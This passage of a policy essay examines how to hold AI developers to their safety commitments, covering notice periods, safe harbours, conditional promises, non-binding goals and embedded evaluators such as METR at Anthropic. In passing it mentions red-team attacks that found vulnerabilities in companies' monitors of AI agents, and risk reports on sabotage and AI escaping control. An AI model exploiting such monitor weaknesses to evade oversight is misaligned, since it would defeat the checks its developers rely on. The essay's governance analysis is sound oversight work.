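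An organisation that revises its own commitments also chooses how to label the changes. Anthropic called it "a minor revision" when it excluded insiders from the threats ASL-3 security must guard against. On 10 July 2026 it "clarified" when it would update the public copy of Claude's Constitution, the document describing how its models should behave. It had promised to do so within 90 days of a relevant internal update, and now promises to do so within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic rewrote the document on 1 January and deployed a model trained on it on 1 June, the deadline would move from 1 April to 30 August. Anthropic may always have meant this, but readers would be better served if someone outside the company classified each change as stricter, looser or neutral.

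A notice period delays the weakening of a commitment, which a version history only records. Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework first and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. A notice rule would let stricter versions take effect at once but delay weaker ones, perhaps by six months.

If Anthropic had been required to give six months' notice of changes, the old ASL-3 standard would still have applied when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Instead, Anthropic excluded insiders from the standard eight days before it came into force. With the notice rule, the company would have had to secure the model against those employees, delay the release or break its policy. Notice would have been less of a burden for the February 2026 rewrite, which took a year to prepare. Anthropic could have published a draft halfway through, and people who had relied on the promise to pause could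 have objected while the draft could still be changed.

Treaties often require notice before a country can leave, but this does not ensure that the country keeps its commitments in the meantime. A country leaving the Paris climate agreement has to wait a year after giving notice. When President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, he said it would stop implementing the agreement that same day, although it remained a member until November 2020.

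A long notice period could also bind a company to a rule that turns out to be harmful. The notice requirement therefore needs an exception for emergencies, preferably one that someone outside the company has to approve.

### Protection for honest misses

An organisation that misses a target after trying hard may face the same criticism as one that never tried. It then has a reason to avoid difficult targets. Protecting organisations that tried hard from this criticism could remove that reason, if outsiders can tell which ones did.

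Since 1995, the US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act has given companies a safe harbour from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, including managers' plans and objectives. Investors who sue over such a statement generally lose if the company labelled it as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also lose if they cannot prove that the company knew the statement was false. The government can still bring a case under the safe harbour.

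In 2001, Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson reported that, in a sample of about 500 computer and drug companies, more companies published forecasts after the law than before it, and they also published more forecasts. The law protected all listed companies at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. But the increase was larger among companies at greater risk of being sued, as we would expect if the law caused it.

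The protection did not remove the fear of lawsuits. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk examined 827 lawsuits that investors filed over companies' disclosures between 1996 and 2005. They found in 2009 that companies disclosed less after being sued, especially statements for which investors could later hold them accountable.

Safe harbours can also protect dishonesty. Several American appeals courts have read the law as protecting forecasts that companies knew were false, as long as the accompanying warnings were good enough. Profit forecasts also differ from promises, because investors mainly want forecasts to be accurate. The research shows that legal protection can make companies say more about the future, but not that it makes them set more ambitious goals.

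The model can help in designing such protection. Suppose the firm can halve its chance of a miss with effort that costs 3.

| Penalty for a miss | Firm's best choice | Chance of missing |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | Promise 5 and make no effort | 25% |
| Always 5 | Promise 10 and make no effort | 100% |
| 5 if the firm made the effort, 10 if it did not | Promise 10 and make the effort | 50% |

Firms make demanding promises and do real work when the penalty for missing a commitment is lower only for those that tried to meet it. If the penalty is lower for every firm, the promises are empty. Someone therefore has to verify the effort, which organisations could make easier by committing in advance to a budget or a number of staff, as Williams and Freund suggested for Anthropic's safety goals. SB 53's good-faith exception is closer to the securities rule, since it protects reasonable statements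 but not a company that tried and failed to follow its framework.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that will keep a promise only if its rivals behave in a certain way can say so when it makes the promise. Readers then know what the company has committed to, and the rivals know what they could gain by cooperating. The main difficulty is writing a condition that people can observe.

Climate diplomacy offers a good and a bad example of conditional commitments. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including developed countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Anyone could follow the count, and the threshold was met when Russia ratified the treaty, even though the United States had refused. It took effect in 2005. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020, and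 by 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable" reductions. The wording left plenty of room to argue about what was comparable, and the EU never raised its target to 30%. The 20% target survived because it did not depend on other countries.

Anthropic's conditions are closer to the European ones, because the company will often be unable to tell whether its competitors have met them. A better clause would name the competitors, describe something they would have to publish, and specify what Anthropic would do in response and how many days it would have to do it. It would also keep an unconditional minimum in case no competitor acts.

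Even a clear condition may have little influence on rivals that, as Karnofsky fears, would treat a pause as an opportunity, but if the offer were precise, others could at least see who had declined it.

### Reviewing the text as well as compliance

Many reviews check only whether an organisation followed its policy. Anthropic's annual third-party review, for instance, covers its main procedural commitments. A company can make such a review easier to pass by weakening its policy, so someone also has to judge the policy itself and compare each version with the last.

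Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve AI developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Anyone could apply them to a later version of a framework, and a weakened clause should lower the score. But the weights matter a lot. If a promise to halt development counts for little more than a promise to train staff, a developer could raise its score by replacing the first with a few of the second.

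The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades what companies do as well as what they write. It gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The rankings do not show whether a poor grade has led any developer to strengthen its framework.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature. AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that reviewers could cleanly verify or refute, and there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. If she is right, reviewers should start by pressing companies to write claims that evidence could contradict, because a thorough audit of a vague policy would reveal little.

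### Goals without penalties

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy intended to separate measurement from penalties. Anthropic publicly grades its progress on the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap but does not treat them as binding. Its Risk Reports describe what its models can do, what safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. Under the policy, finding a high risk does not automatically require a pause, so Anthropic should have less reason to understate the risk.

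For most of the goals, Anthropic also records how confident it was of reaching them. This helps readers judge how demanding a goal was, which a list of successes would not do. The table shows the goals from February 2026 that the company has since completed or retired.

| Goal | Confidence stated in advance | Target date | Outcome, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | High | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
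| Choose and begin experimental security projects | High | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| Publish policy proposals | None stated | 1 July 2026 | Done by 8 July |
| Check that models follow their Constitution | Moderate or high, depending on the part | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | Moderate | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

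The jailbreak goal is the best result, because it was demanding and the company had admitted it might fail. The two high-confidence goals required only a report and a choice of projects. Such a mixture is reasonable for a first round, but it means the share of goals met is not very informative.

The data goal also included an opt-out. Its summary committed Anthropic to setting new goals based on the report, but its details allowed Anthropic to announce that it would not. On 5 May it chose not to set them, explaining that other internal processes would provide enough pressure. It was already starting a major project on the subject, so the work may have gone ahead anyway, but outsiders lost a dated goal they could check.

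After Anthropic retired the goal on its Constitution, the Roadmap had no dated goal for alignment. It still included the promise to update the public document, and Anthropic said it was considering which alignment goals would be most effective. One of the Roadmap's new policy goals, due in January 2027, is to publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why Anthropic decided against one. That goal would be hard to miss, since either document would meet it.

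Outside reviews of the Risk Reports have been more revealing than the grades. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on AI that automates research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR expected the company to revise the public version of the report.

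The August report had a different problem: its public version described the speed-up from AI less precisely than its private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

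This partly supports the idea behind the Risk Reports. Anthropic wrote down its doubts and let an outsider read them, which it might not have done if a doubling had required it to stop work. But the public version sounded more certain than the private one, so Anthropic still had some reason to present the result favourably even without that requirement.

GovAI objects that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, although the company has arranged several reviews that the policy did not require. Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the policy's contents whenever it likes, so the arrangement depends on trust. Publishing confidence levels and old wording addresses some of these objections by letting outsiders judge progress themselves,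 but Anthropic still sets the goals. An outside panel could set one or two of them each year, and Anthropic could keep those goals non-binding.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A reviewer who sees only published documents cannot check much of what is in them. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine this material and publish their conclusions. It says these evaluators should have expertise and own no shares in the company they assess.

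Anthropic started working with METR in October 2026. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions within categories defined in advance, but it decides what falls within them.

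OpenAI and three other developers had already taken part in a pilot that began in February 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses risks from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, except in the cases noted in the report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much redactions can remove. METR studied unreleased models' test scores, internal training data and interviews with researchers. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Brinsa reports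 that readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR would have liked.

METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This modest protection stops a company from making a weakly supported conclusion look like a full account. METR gathered much of this evidence before the October announcement, and Anthropic could redact anything non-public, so the newer terms may let METR disclose more.

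A company's formal powers don't reliably predict what readers will see. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. That lighter review relied only on the internal Risk Report, whereas the November assessment used much more sensitive material and readers saw less of it. Deeper access probably increases the tension between using good evidence and publishing it, since the best evidence about a company's progress is also what its competitors would most like to have.

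One remedy is for the reviewer to judge the redactions. METR (2026) did this in March for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the unredacted text and assessed, among other things, how much Anthropic had removed and whether its public reasons were sound.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and entirely dependent on its permission. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed accountants' independence rules.

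The objection about size has weakened, because METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR's *Updates* also suggests that working closely with companies has not stopped its staff from finding faults. One of them spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, and a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a researcher from Redwood Research, found more. The objection about permission is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR and, as SE Gyges points out, can revoke any authority it has given. An embedded evaluator is therefore a useful check on a company's promises, but the company could also weaken its promise of access. A law could make that access harder to withdraw, and Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

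### What raters should reward

The designs so far mostly change what happens when an organisation retreats or fails. A rater can also change what it gains by promising. Suppose an influential rater gives the firm in the model an extra reward of x for the stringency of its target, whether or not it meets it. The payoff becomes:

2x − 10 × (x/10)² = 2x − x²/10

The firm's net payoff keeps rising until its promise, x, reaches 10, so it promises 10 and is certain to miss. It collects 20 in rewards and loses 10 for the miss. A rater who grades only the text of a safety framework creates this incentive to overpromise.

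Now suppose the rater pays the same reward only if the firm meets the target. The firm receives it with probability 1 − (x/10)², and its payoff is:

x + x × (1 − (x/10)²) − 10 × (x/10)² = 2x − x²/10 − x³/100

The best target rises from 5 to about 5.5, which the firm misses about 30% of the time. The increase is small because a harder target makes the firm less likely to receive the reward. The increase is larger if effort can halve the firm's chance of missing the target.

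| Extra reward | Best target without effort (chance of missing) | Best target with effort (chance of missing) | Most the firm would pay for the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 (25%) | 10 (50%) | 2.5 |
| x for the promise alone | 10 (100%) | 10 (50%) | 5 |
| x if the firm keeps the promise | 5.5 (30%) | 8.7 (38%) | 4 |

Rewarding a firm for making a promise, whether or not it keeps it, motivates the most effort, because a firm with a target of 10 is certain to be penalised if it doesn't make the effort. But if the effort costs more than 5, the firm takes the reward and misses the target. Rewarding a firm only for keeping its promise also makes it willing to spend more on effort, without making it profitable to announce a target it is certain to miss.

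Raters should give organisations more credit for keeping a demanding promise than for keeping an easy one. Diving competitions multiply the judges' marks for a dive by its degree of difficulty, so a perfect easy dive earns a modest score and a failed hard one earns nothing. Divers choose their dives, but the sport's governing body sets each dive's degree of difficulty.

A rater of published commitments would likewise need an estimate of difficulty that doesn't come from the organisation being rated. For a climate target, this could be the gap between the target and the emissions expected without further effort. For an AI safety framework, experts could estimate how hard each clause would be to follow before anything triggers it. The rater would also have to wait, because nobody knows in 2026 whether a company will keep a promise for 2030. Meanwhile, it could give partial credit for interim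 results and withdraw that credit if the company drops the promise.

### How the designs compare

The designs work better together than alone. For example, penalising silence keeps organisations in a scheme where a minimum can apply, and a version history lets reviewers compare versions. Relocation is the hardest change to prevent because most of these designs apply to one document at a time. Anthropic's Roadmap resembles relocation in one respect, since some of the company's safety work now appears as non-binding goals instead of requirements.

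| Design | Weakening | Blurring | Dropping | Relocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum content set by outsiders | Prevents it below the minimum | Helps if the minimum requires numbers or tests | Prevents it for required clauses | Helps if the minimum applies to the enforceable document |
| Cost for silence | Little effect | Helps only if vague statements count as silence | Strong deterrent | Little effect |
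| Public version history with reasons | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it only if the history covers every policy |
| Notice before a weaker version | Delays it | Delays it if vaguer wording counts as weaker | Delays it | Delays it if a move counts as weakening |
| Protection for honest misses | Reduces the motive | Reduces the motive | Reduces the motive | Reduces the motive if it covers the enforceable document |
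| Conditions on rivals' conduct | Limits it to stated cases | Makes it worse if the conditions are vague | Removes one excuse | No effect |
| Graded, non-binding goals | Exposes changes, but the author can set easy goals | Weak if the author does the grading | Records it | May encourage it |
| Outside review, including embedded evaluators | Exposes it if reviewers compare versions | Helps if reviewers insist on checkable claims | Exposes it | Exposes it if reviewers compare documents |
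| Credit for demanding promises kept | Reduces the motive | Strong deterrent, since nobody can show that a vague promise was kept | Reduces the motive | Helps if enforceable promises earn more |
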